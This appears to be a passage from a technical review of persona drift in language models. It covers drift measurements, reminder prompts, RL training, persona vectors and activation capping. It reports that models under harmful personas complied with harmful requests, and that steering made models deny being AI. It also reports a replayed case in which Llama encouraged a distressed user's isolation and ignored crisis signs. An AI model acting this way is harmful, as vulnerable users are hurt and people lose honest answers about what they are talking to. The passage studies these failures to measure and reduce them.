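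The judge and the human agreed closely on refusals (κ = 0.96), so those findings are solid. They agreed less on the questions about the character's life (κ = 0.44). For general tasks, where the judge had to pick the better of two answers, it agreed with the human 58% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance (κ = 0.12). The researchers attribute the low agreement to pairs in which both answers were equally good or equally bad. That is a reasonable explanation, but the trend in general task quality still depends on a judge that agreed with the human little more often than chance. On the 1-to-5 ratings of dialogue replies, the judge matched the human exactly 64% of the time and was within a point 94% of the time.

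Each dialogue also used a fixed list of user messages. A real user might complain when the model stops sounding like Lestat, and the complaint could restore the character or worsen the drift.

### The attention explanation from 2024

In an early attempt to measure this kind of fading, Li, Liu and colleagues had two chatbots with system prompts talk to each other (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, 2024). They found significant drift within eight rounds in models such as LLaMA-2-70B, which is now several generations old.

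"Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs" attributes part of the drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so a longer conversation leaves less for the system prompt. A 200-token prompt makes up half of a 400-token context but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. Models don't spread attention evenly, so the prompt's influence may not shrink that fast. The paper's proposed remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention at each step and lowers the rest. It works inside the network, so a deployer who rents a model through a company's servers usually can't apply it.

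Attention decay probably contributes to drift, but the newer results suggest that the content of the conversation also matters. Interviews and task dialogues of the same length should dilute the system prompt about equally, yet they didn't weaken the character equally. Attention decay also explains less about drift in the default assistant, because that character comes from training and the context may not contain a description of it.

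### Fifty-seven donated coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the default assistant changes during long coding work. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions with Claude Code and Codex CLI, programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many hours. The longest session contained 2,484 user messages. Eight sessions involved research or writing, and nearly all the rest involved software development.

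The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy one question, and threw the copy away. Their main test used five questions, including which programming language the model liked best, whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs, and which part of itself it would redesign.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched the manner of a reserved assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 when it said that it didn't have preferences in the way humans do and then discussed the strengths of several programming languages. Later in a real session, it chose Python because the feedback loop was instant, and scored 0.

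A long prompt might change a model's answers regardless of its content, so as a control, the researchers replaced the real session with meaningless filler that had the same length in characters and the same pattern of turns. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. On a scale of 0 to 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.38 after filler and 1.67 after the real session, a gap of 0.71.

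The gap doesn't show where a model started. Claude Opus 4.1's gap of −0.05 looks like perfect stability, but the model scored only 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session, and it spoke freely about its tastes in both conditions. Anyone using this measure should report both averages along with the gap.

Of the 23 models in the main comparison, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, although the Kimi figure comes from a single point in the session. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted its gap. All 23 results come from one session in which a Claude model had written the assistant's side. GPT and Gemini models were therefore continuing from Claude's replies, and their gaps may reflect imitation of Claude's manner more than loss of their own.

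Questions with a fixed answer, such as 7 times 8, showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models that received them, and a small negative gap in the other, where a missing answer distorted the score. Answers to identity questions such as "Who are you?" also changed little. Across six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 for these questions, compared with 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?". The models still identified themselves much as before, but they became more likely to claim tastes and experiences, which some deployers may find charming and others misleading. The scoring treats a disclaimer as the right answer, so it measures a change in manner but not whether that change is bad.

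### All the sessions, and other judges

The average gap was smaller across all 57 sessions, at 0.165 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model and the usual judge. When Ding and colleagues had five different judges score the answers, the averages ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so whether this model shows noticeable drift, and in which direction, depends on the judge. Pooling all five judges gave an average of 0.037, or about 1% of the scale.

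The ranking of models held up better. Haiku 4.5 (0.62) and GPT-5.5 (0.49) drifted more than Sonnet 5 (0.16) and Opus 4.8 (0.04), and every judge gave the first pair larger gaps than the second. Qwen3-32B, scored by a judge from another company, had a positive gap in all 57 sessions. In September 2026 the researchers added three newer models on ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model, 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra 0.01. A deployer can't assume that a newer model will drift less, even one from the same company.

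Shuffling a session's content, or replacing it with someone else's, shifted the answers about as much as the real session did. The shift therefore seems to come from real working text in general, not from anything specific to that user's exchange with the assistant.

That may also explain why context compaction doesn't undo the shift. When a session gets too long, coding programs compact it by replacing the older part of the history with a summary. Across the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average gap changed by −0.03 from before to after, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to count as no meaningful change. If almost any stretch of real work is enough to shift the assistant's manner, a summary and a few new messages would be enough too.

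### What it does to the output

Drift matters more when a program has to read the model's replies. In a separate test, the researchers asked for a single bash command (a text instruction to a computer) with no introduction or formatting, and a short program checked the result. The four Claude models tested broke this rule more often after the real session than after filler. Models from other companies mostly followed it, but several wrote far longer replies. In the main session, the typical Claude reply was 2.3 to 7.9 times as long as after filler, depending on the model. Replies that obeyed the rule in both conditions were still about six times as long.

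When the researchers made the request stricter, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for exactly one word or an exact piece of structured data, the real session no longer made a difference. Deployers whose software depends on the format should therefore specify it down to the character where possible, though newer models often passed the format tests nearly every time anyway.

A real session can also help. When three models had to continue the coding task by calling a tool, they filled in the details of the call more accurately after the real session than after an unrelated one of the same length. For Sonnet 4.6, the average advantage was 0.324 when the next step belonged to the same kind of task and 0.024 when it didn't, which suggests the model was using facts it had read about the files and errors. The models often failed to produce a usable call, which weakens this evidence. When the researchers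 counted each failure as zero, the advantage remained statistically significant for only one model.

### A short reminder and its placebo

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the change by inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens into the conversation. In the first of two messages, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. In the second, the user asks for a one-line command. The researchers wrote the model's replies to both messages in advance.

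They compared this with placebo exchanges of the same shape that had nothing to do with identity. These were the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions:

| Text added to the session | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: writing short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo: writing numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder exchange | 2.91 |
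| The same instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The reminder's content clearly matters, since it outperformed the unit conversions by 0.91. But the placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the reminder's improvement, so any brief, orderly exchange helps somewhat. Repeating the instructions worked slightly better than the reminder but took about twice as much text.

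A score of 2.91 is also less impressive than it sounds. The reminder tells the model that it has no preferences, and the judge gives full marks when the model repeats this. The high score shows that the model followed a recent instruction, and it would be the same whether or not any of the earlier state had returned. The reminder raised scores even in models that had barely drifted, and the researchers describe it as a general reset.

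The effect was still near the top of the scale 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded towards zero. However, the reminder's identity content added almost nothing on output formats that the reminder didn't demonstrate. Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of these tests with no addition, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions. A deployer who only wants cleaner output could therefore insert any short, well-formatted example.

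The same reminder would be a mistake for an assigned persona, because telling Nell that she is an AI assistant without opinions would make her more likely to drift into that character. A reminder written for Nell, with her name, manner and limits, seems worth trying, but Ding and colleagues tested only the default assistant.

### When the other speaker is also a model

When two models talk to each other, each one reads the other's output as its input, and small tendencies can build up without the variety that a user usually brings. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a claim and the other opposing it.

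The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and tracked how the replies moved. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started near the other models' replies and ended in a region of their own. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread within its own. The regions also appeared when the researchers dropped the debating roles and when they repeated some of the debates. Each model therefore ended up with its own way of talking, though 20 turns is too short to show that it would have kept it.

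When two different models debated each other, their final replies were usually closer together than when each debated a copy of itself, by 23.6% on average over 17 pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the distance between them, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Some models also moved further toward their partner than others did. On a scale where 0 is where a model ends after debating its own copy and 1 is where its partner ends after doing the same, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Part of the movement was toward neither of these points.

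Models picked up habits from their partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners started doing so too. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. GPT models told to oppose a claim also grew more supportive of it, while Grok held its position. A model in a group of agents can therefore drift from its assigned role because of its partner's influence as well as its own default behaviour.

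Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, call the extreme case of drift echoing, in which one model gradually mirrors the other. They traced part of the problem to how software labels the transcript. When one model plays a client and another plays a counsellor, each line is written by one model and addressed to the other. If both models receive one shared transcript, the client model may fail to distinguish its own lines from the counsellor's. Luo and Laban stored the speaker of every line and relabelled the history as "self" and "partner" for each model before it replied. In tests with 50 personas and three models, this reduced persona drift, and human checkers found no echoing. The fix is easy, and anyone simulating patients or customers should probably make it first.

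Their measure of drift is also cheap. They ask the character a few questions before the conversation starts, repeat them later, and convert both answers into lists of numbers:

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the first answer were (1, 0) and a later one (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the drift 0.2. This measure needs no judge, but it can't distinguish a broken character from one who has developed. The questions covered the client's concerns, emotions and motivations, so a client who arrived anxious and left reassured would be scored as drifting even if the portrayal was perfect.

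### A slow slide or a sudden switch

In *Persistent Personas?*, fidelity declined gradually over tens of rounds. Ding and colleagues found a more abrupt change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, meaning one message from either side. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but a gap of 0.68 by step 25. After that, the gaps mostly stayed the same, and across the 57 sessions they were slightly smaller in the last third than in the first.

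These results may conflict less than they seem to. A coding session is recognizable from its first lines, so a model can settle into the matching manner almost at once. With an assigned persona, the system prompt and earlier in-character replies reinforce the character while each new request draws the model away from it, so its manner could take much longer to settle.

Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. If a character disappeared completely in a single round in each of 100 conversations, at round 1 in the first, round 2 in the second, and so on, the average would decline in a straight line, although no individual character faded. The curves in *Persistent Personas?* combine several characters and models, so they can't show whether individual characters faded or disappeared suddenly. Bigelow and colleagues' model allows for both. Paul's disappearance was sudden, but it had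 a different cause.

The evidence about coding is mixed. Lu and colleagues tracked activations over conversations of up to 15 turns and found that coding kept models close to the default assistant. Those conversations were much shorter than the donated sessions, but Sonnet 4.5's early change suggests that length isn't the only difference. A model's activations and its answers to questions about itself may not change together.

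Testing at only one length can miss drift that happens earlier or later. A five-round test would have missed most of the fading in Lestat, and comparing step 100 of a coding session with step 1,000 would have made the assistant look stable, because it had already changed by step 100.

### How to run the measurement

Someone responsible for Nell could adapt these methods in a day or two. They would first need to decide what counts as drift for Nell, which might include writing long lists but not a change of mood when a caller becomes upset.

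The test conversations should look like the ones Nell will really have, which are mostly task conversations. An interview about her life would flatter her. The tester should cut each conversation at several points, for example after 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, with more of them early on, and put every question to a disposable copy. Each question needs to go to four versions of the model:

- Nell with the real conversation
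- Nell with no conversation, to show how she starts
- Nell with filler of the same length, to show what length does by itself
- the model with no persona, after its own replies to the same callers, to show whether Nell is turning into it

In the last version, the model needs to write its own replies. If the tester deletes only the persona text and leaves Nell's replies in place, those replies may sustain the character, as human conversation did with Paul.

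The questions should include some that drift shouldn't affect, such as simple arithmetic. If those answers change too, either the conversation is impairing the model more broadly or the scoring is faulty. Researchers should also check whether the wording of the questions affects the answers. Ding and colleagues began theirs by asking the model to set the coding task aside, which might have invited a more personal answer. When they removed that sentence from both conditions, they still found a gap of 1.18 for Sonnet 4.5 late in the session.

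A handful of answers is too few to measure the gap reliably. With five answers per condition, one judge gave Haiku 4.5 a gap of 0.80 and another gave it −0.20, but with 125 answers per condition, the same judges gave 0.90 and 0.82. With 25 answers per condition, Sonnet 4.5's gap at step 1 was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 1.08. Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many answers, and more if the answers resemble one another.

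A person should then score a sample of perhaps 50 answers for each type of question, without knowing which version produced them or how late in the conversation they came. The person and the judge need to agree well on every type, because an overall average would have hidden the judge that did little better than chance on general tasks. The tester should also recalculate the gap with a judge from a different company. Two judges can agree reasonably well on individual answers and still disagree about a small gap, in which case the tester should report that the test couldn't detect one. Anything a short program can check, such as reply length, format or whether Nell gave her name, doesn't need a judge.

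Finally, the tester should plot the individual conversations beside the average. If most decline slowly, restating Nell's part at intervals may be enough. If each one holds steady and then drops, the tester should look at the message just before the drop.

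## Holding a character steady

The remedies for drift available to a deployer depend on how much of the system they control. Anyone can change the text the model reads. Training requires either access to the weights or a company that will fine-tune its model for a customer. Changing activations requires running code inside the network as it generates text, so in practice the deployer usually has to run an open model themselves.

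Researchers have tried all three remedies, but with different characters and measures, so it makes little sense to rank the remedies by their reported percentages.

### Repeating the persona

Anchoring keeps the persona text at the start of the context on every turn, but Lestat still faded in *Persistent Personas?* even though his description stayed in place. A deployer can also repeat the description just before the next reply. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another copy of DeepSeek played the friend. Each speaker took 14 turns per conversation.

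The researchers chose ADHD because an established questionnaire lets observers score its symptoms. After every four turns, four LLM judges read only those four turns and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. When the students received no reminders, their average score fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last, when they showed few of the symptoms in their system prompts.

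The simplest remedies were to repeat the whole persona or to send two sentences telling the model to remember it. The software sent these either after the second, fourth and sixth checks or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value at the first check.

A more elaborate remedy used another model as a monitor. It was given the persona, the last four turns, and each symptom's ratings from the first and current checks, and it wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to show more or less of. If the student had become unusually focused, for example, the instructions might have been to lose the thread halfway through a story. The researchers tried these specific instructions only when drift triggered them.

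| Text sent to the model | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in later drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

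The percentages come from a statistical model of how fast the scores fell after the second check, when corrections could begin. Over that period, students without reminders lost 2.39 points per check and students with specific instructions lost 0.32, which is 87% less. The benefit looks smaller over the whole conversation because the students had already lost several points before the first instruction could take effect. The average score fell by 19.9 points without reminders and by 7.7 with specific instructions, which is about 61% less.

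Repeating the full persona worked better on average than the short reminder. The researchers call this advantage tentative because it wasn't statistically significant when they analysed the strong and moderate versions of the persona separately. With the moderate version, the short reminders weren't significantly better than no reminder. A brief pointer back to the system prompt may be enough for a vivid character but not for a subtle one, so repeating the whole description would be safer for someone as mild as Nell, the vet's receptionist.

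Waiting for drift before intervening had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule. It typically took four copies of the persona or five short reminders, compared with three reminders on the fixed schedule. A trigger also can't respond until the character has slipped. A better-chosen threshold might change this result, but a deployer who uses a simple schedule probably loses little.

Each correction stayed in the model's context for one reply before the software removed it. When the full persona was sent on the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points from one check to the next if a correction came between them, and fell by an average of 5.19 if none did. This comparison overstates the effect because the second group includes the steep early fall, but it suggests that the benefit wore off quickly. Leaving the correction in the conversation might make the benefit last. The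 reminder that Ding and colleagues used stayed in the history and still worked 100 messages later, although it restored the default assistant rather than an assigned character.

### What the 87% might be measuring

Unlike the other remedies, the specific instructions used the latest turns and a rating for each symptom, and a second model wrote them afresh each time. Any of these differences could be responsible for their advantage. Timing can't explain all of it, because repeating the full persona with the same kind of trigger achieved only 38%. A monitor that read the conversation without any ratings would need far fewer resources and might work just as well, but Leins and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

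The monitor also saw the same 18 symptoms that the judges would score. If the rating for restlessness had dropped, the monitor could tell the student to act restless, and the next score would probably rise whether or not the portrayal had become more convincing.

Some of the measured drift may not have been a fault, because the judges saw only four turns at a time. A student who has already told her friend about losing her homework has no reason to mention it again twenty turns later, so her score could fall even though someone who had heard the whole conversation would notice no change in her. An instruction to bring up the symptom again would then raise the score and make the conversation less natural, but the researchers didn't measure naturalness.

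The target for each symptom was the student's own score at the first check, so if a model began with a caricature of ADHD, a successful correction would preserve the caricature. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a stable character isn't necessarily accurate. They recommend repeating the full persona on a fixed schedule as a reasonable baseline. Repetition needs no monitoring, whereas the specific instructions needed four judges at every check and a monitor.

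### Rewarding consistent lines

Reminders have to counteract habits the model learned in post-training. A model playing a depressed patient may cheer up after a few kind words from the therapist, probably because its training favoured a helpful and upbeat manner. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to change such habits by training Llama 3.1 8B to play a patient, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a chat partner with a life story. A second model, which they didn't train, played the therapist, the teacher or the other chat partner.

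Their reward came from a judge, Llama 70B, which compared each line with the persona description and gave 1 if the two were consistent and 0 if they weren't. If P is the description, r₁ to r_T are the character's lines and J is the judge's verdict, the consistency of a whole dialogue is

C = (1/T) × [J(P, r₁) + J(P, r₂) + … + J(P, r_T)]

A patient would score 0.7 if seven of its ten lines fit the description. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raised the probability of the kinds of line that earned a reward, while limiting how much each update could change the model. The model generated each line from the whole dialogue so far, so the training also covered staying in character late in a conversation.

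The researchers had two other measures. One checked each line against the character's earlier lines, and the other checked whether questions about the persona would get the same answers from the dialogue as from the description. They used only the first measure as a reward, partly because it required less computation.

Training raised the model's consistency with its description by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. It also did better than two other training methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on example dialogues. Consistency stayed high in dialogues of up to 60 turns. The paper's abstract instead reports that inconsistency fell by over 55%, which is a different quantity. For example, if consistency rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it grows by half, while inconsistency falls by three quarters, from 0.4 to 0.1.

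The same measure served as the reward and the main test, so the model may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. People also rated ten dialogues from the trained model, and their ratings supported the improvement. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human raters 77% of the time according to the paper's text, or 80% according to its table. The human raters agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. The judge therefore seems no worse than a typical rater, but people don't agree very well about what counts as consistent.

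Like Luo and Laban's measure of drift, this reward would penalise a simulated patient for improving during good therapy. A trainee therapist who practised on a patient trained this way might conclude that nothing helps. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the problem. One possible remedy, which they didn't test, is to include the change in the description, for example by saying that the patient becomes more open once the therapist has earned her trust.

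Maiya and colleagues trained each persona separately, but here one training run covered many patients or students, because the model was learning to follow whatever description it was given. That suits a training programme that needs a hundred different patients.

Later work rewards more than agreement with a description. *Character-R1* (2026) gives a model several rewards for reasoning as its character would, and reports better knowledge, persona and memory on role-playing tests. The AI company MiniMax makes role-play a separate part of its models' training. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), it penalises specific faults, such as dropping the character or breaking the logic of the story, because people agree more easily on faults than on what makes a good performance. MiniMax also trains on feedback from users of its products, and says that scores on its role-play test correlate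 strongly with user engagement. Engagement is a doubtful guide to fidelity, though, because users may enjoy being flattered by a character even when the original would never flatter them.

### Persona vectors

Another option, for a deployer with access to a model's activations, is to change them as the model writes. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. As Lambert explains the method, it starts with a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it, and the target model answers under both. Subtracting the target model's average activations under the suppressing prompts from those under the encouraging prompts gives the trait's vector, v. The pirate direction came from the same kind of subtraction.

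To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of the vector at every token:

h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Lambert also describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues, who made ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality traits. For nine of the ten, the measured trait changed almost in proportion to α, and adding two vectors combined their effects. In principle, someone could therefore set a character's temperament by choosing the strength of each trait.

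The projection onto the same vectors at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show each trait, so software can flag a sycophantic reply before the user sees it. Developers can also use the vectors to find training examples that are likely to change a model's character.

To stop a model from learning flattery, developers can also add the flattery vector while they fine-tune it. Training on flattering examples would normally change the model's weights to match them. When the vector already supplies the flattery, the weights need to change less, and the developers can remove the vector afterwards. *VSPO* (2026) applies steering during reinforcement learning for the opposite purpose, to make a wanted change in behaviour last.

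Steering often changes more than the intended trait. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested pairs of behaviours in three models and found that steering one significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of pairs. Many of these side effects lay along a single dimension, from long, explanatory replies to terse ones. Steering Nell towards kindness might therefore also make her replies longer, which could delay urgent advice to a caller whose dog can't breathe.

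Steering can also make a model less capable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering settings for four models to change behaviour as much as possible while keeping the loss of ability within a fixed limit. When the limit was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings that steered at all both preserved the change in behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Deployers should therefore retest a setting on questions that weren't used to choose it.

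### Finding the direction of the assistant

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that would describe the whole character instead of one trait. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how the speaker viewed people who take credit for others' work, since a diplomat and a grouch should answer it differently.

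A judge removed the replies that didn't portray the role. The researchers separated the remaining replies that were fully in character from those in which the model still called itself an AI, then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each group to get a role vector. A single role could therefore produce two vectors.

The strongest direction of variation among these vectors had the default assistant near one end, but nothing guarantees that it will in some other model. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

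v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average of the fully in-character role vectors)

This direction runs from the average of many roles to the assistant, whereas the pirate direction ran from the assistant to one role. It was computed separately at each layer. At each model's middle layer, its cosine similarity with the strongest direction was above 0.71, so the two methods found roughly the same direction.

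Steering along this axis made Llama deny being a language model, and it had a similar effect on Qwen. When told it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally said it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style whatever role they had.

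### Which conversations move the model

Lu and colleagues had other models play users with varied backgrounds to see how conversations move a model along the axis. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. During coding and writing help, all three models stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user.

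The researchers then tested whether the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis. They fitted a regression to embeddings of 15,000 messages. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

These two figures are consistent if each message largely resets the model's position. Suppose a user asks two coding questions in a row. We can predict from the second question that the model will be near the assistant end, but not how far it will move, because that also depends on where it was before. If the user had talked about grief in the previous turn, the same coding question would produce a large move.

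This is fairly good news for someone who wants to keep the default assistant in place, because a few ordinary requests may bring it back. In one conversation, the user gave Qwen an unethical persona and later asked for a series of everyday explanations. Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused a harmful request on half of the attempts, after complying with earlier harmful requests. The same tendency makes an assigned persona harder to maintain, and it may partly explain why requests for recipes and travel plans weakened the Lestat persona faster than interviews did. However, a user's messages also depend on what the model has already said, so the regression doesn't show that the earlier conversation is irrelevant.

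Across 2,750 openings that asked Qwen to play a role, a reply's distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave harmful answers more often. Harm very rarely followed replies near the assistant end, so distance is more useful as a warning that something could go wrong than as proof that it has.

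### Putting a floor under the assistant

Ordinary steering pushes every token by the same amount, including tokens that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activations onto the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5 and a token's projection is 2. Then 2 − 5 = −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v adds 3v, which raises the projection to exactly 5 if v has length 1. If the projection had been 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 would be 0, and the activations would not change.

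In a toy network with two activations per token and an axis of (0.8, 0.6), the activations (1, 2) have a projection of 2 onto the axis. Adding 3 × (0.8, 0.6) gives (3.4, 3.8), which has a projection of 5. The component at right angles to the axis is 1 before and after, so the correction does not change anything the network represents in that direction.

The length of v matters because if someone subtracted the averages, got a vector of length 2 and forgot to rescale it, adding 3v would raise ⟨h, v⟩ from 2 to 14. The name "capping" is slightly confusing because this version sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a floor and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

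To choose τ, Lu and colleagues computed the projections of 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some in character, and tried four points in the distribution. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that this is close to the default assistant's average projection, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly, as well as those that have drifted away from the assistant persona. Capping one layer wasn't enough to be useful. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network.

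The main test used 1,100 prompts that gave the model a persona likely to go along with harmful requests. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. The researchers measured no overall loss of ability across tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly.

A 60% reduction is useful, but it would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of replies harmful, because prompts like these had produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time. The researchers also used these same prompts and ability tests to pick the best settings from many combinations, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new prompts.

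The evidence that capping helps with ordinary drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. Llama eventually encouraged this and failed to address clear signs of a crisis. With capping, its replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with others. The replay reused the original user messages, so they didn't change in response to the better replies. A real person might have calmed down sooner or pushed harder for Llama to act as a companion again.

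### Where capping may not carry over

Lu and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025, which answered without reasoning first. They say that none was a frontier model and that others need to repeat the work on reasoning models and on models that use only some of their weights for each token. They also doubt that a single linear direction can capture everything about the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't claim that it is the only direction that represents the assistant. It also found signs that the differences inside a model between the assistant and role-play partly overlap with those between the assistant and storytelling. If so, capping might make a model worse at writing fiction even without an assigned persona, and none of the four ability tests would have shown this.

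The axis also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but 0.378 for Swahili. Two separately built Swahili axes agreed at 0.886, so random error explains little of the difference.

Yoo and colleagues then placed each language's default assistant on the English axis. Only the English assistant was above the floor that Lu and colleagues had used. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the assistant's typical replies, most of all in the languages with the least text on the web. They didn't measure how this would affect the quality of those replies. In their steering experiments, using the English axis instead of the language's own changed the rate of harmful replies by only about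 two percentage points, so the harm may be small. A clinic that serves Swahili speakers should still set the floor from Swahili conversations and check the results with someone who speaks the language.

For anyone who assigns personas, the most important limit of capping is that it holds the default assistant in place. Lestat is supposed to be far from the assistant end of the axis, so a floor at the assistant's usual level would pull him back toward it on every token, much like the fading that a deployer is trying to prevent. The capped Qwen would still take on a role, but Lu and colleagues tested whether its replies were harmful, not whether it played the role well.

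Other methods use the model's internal state to support the assigned persona. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) trains an internal representation of the persona over a simulated conversation. At each turn, the training moves this representation closer to the correct in-character answer and further from several incorrect ones. This requires correct answers for the character, which are easier to write for Nell's opening hours than for her sense of humour.

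### Matching the remedy to the character

If Nell runs on a model that the practice rents from a large company, her deployer usually can't use split-softmax, persona vectors or capping. The deployer should first confirm that the anchor reaches the model on every turn, then repeat the full description on a fixed schedule, which in the student experiment was once every four of the character's replies. If Nell still drifts, a monitor that writes specific instructions is worth trying, provided that someone judges her on qualities the monitor wasn't told to correct.

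Training makes more sense for a character that must stay consistent across thousands of conversations, or for a class of characters, such as simulated patients for a medical school. The school would need an open model and a way to reward realistic changes in a patient as well as consistency. It would also need to test the trained model's general accuracy, since a simulated patient may have to describe her medication correctly even when she is wrong about its purpose.

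Capping suits an organisation that runs its own open model as a plain assistant and expects emotional conversations. A counselling charity, for example, might want the steady, slightly dull character that capping preserves. Capping is a poor choice for a game with characters such as vampires, where repeating the character's description or training on in-character replies would work better.

Nell is a harder case, because she has a persona of her own and some of her callers will be very upset. A floor set from the default assistant's replies might make her manner less distinctive. Her deployer could instead record where her normal, well-behaved replies fall on the axis and set the floor just below them, so that it changes only replies that fall below her usual range. Nobody seems to have tested this. It also wouldn't prevent the opposite problem, Nell fading into the default assistant, so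 she would still need her reminders.

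## Testing what a character does to accuracy

Suppose a student asks a model playing Charles Darwin what DNA is. If the model explains that DNA carries genetic information, the answer is correct but out of character, because Darwin died in 1882, decades before anyone knew this. If it says he has never heard of DNA, it stays in character but teaches the student nothing about genetics. Saying that DNA is a kind of protein would be both false and out of character.

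The two standards conflict most sharply where the character held a false belief. Darwin thought that every part of the body shed tiny particles, which he called gemmules, that carried traits to the next generation. A model that plays him well will explain this confidently when asked about heredity, and a student who takes the explanation for modern biology will learn something false. A faithful character is therefore unreliable on any subject where the original person was ignorant or mistaken. The role-play also makes the model's own errors harder to spot, because the student can't easily tell whether Darwin made an odd claim or the model invented it.

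For a branded assistant such as Nell, the vet's receptionist, the standards mostly agree, since a good receptionist gives the right opening hours. They conflict only when her role requires her to withhold something the model might know, such as a likely diagnosis. A deployer has to decide which standard applies to each kind of question before testing. A school that wants its Darwin to meet both standards could have the software print a modern correction under his reply, marked as coming from outside the character.

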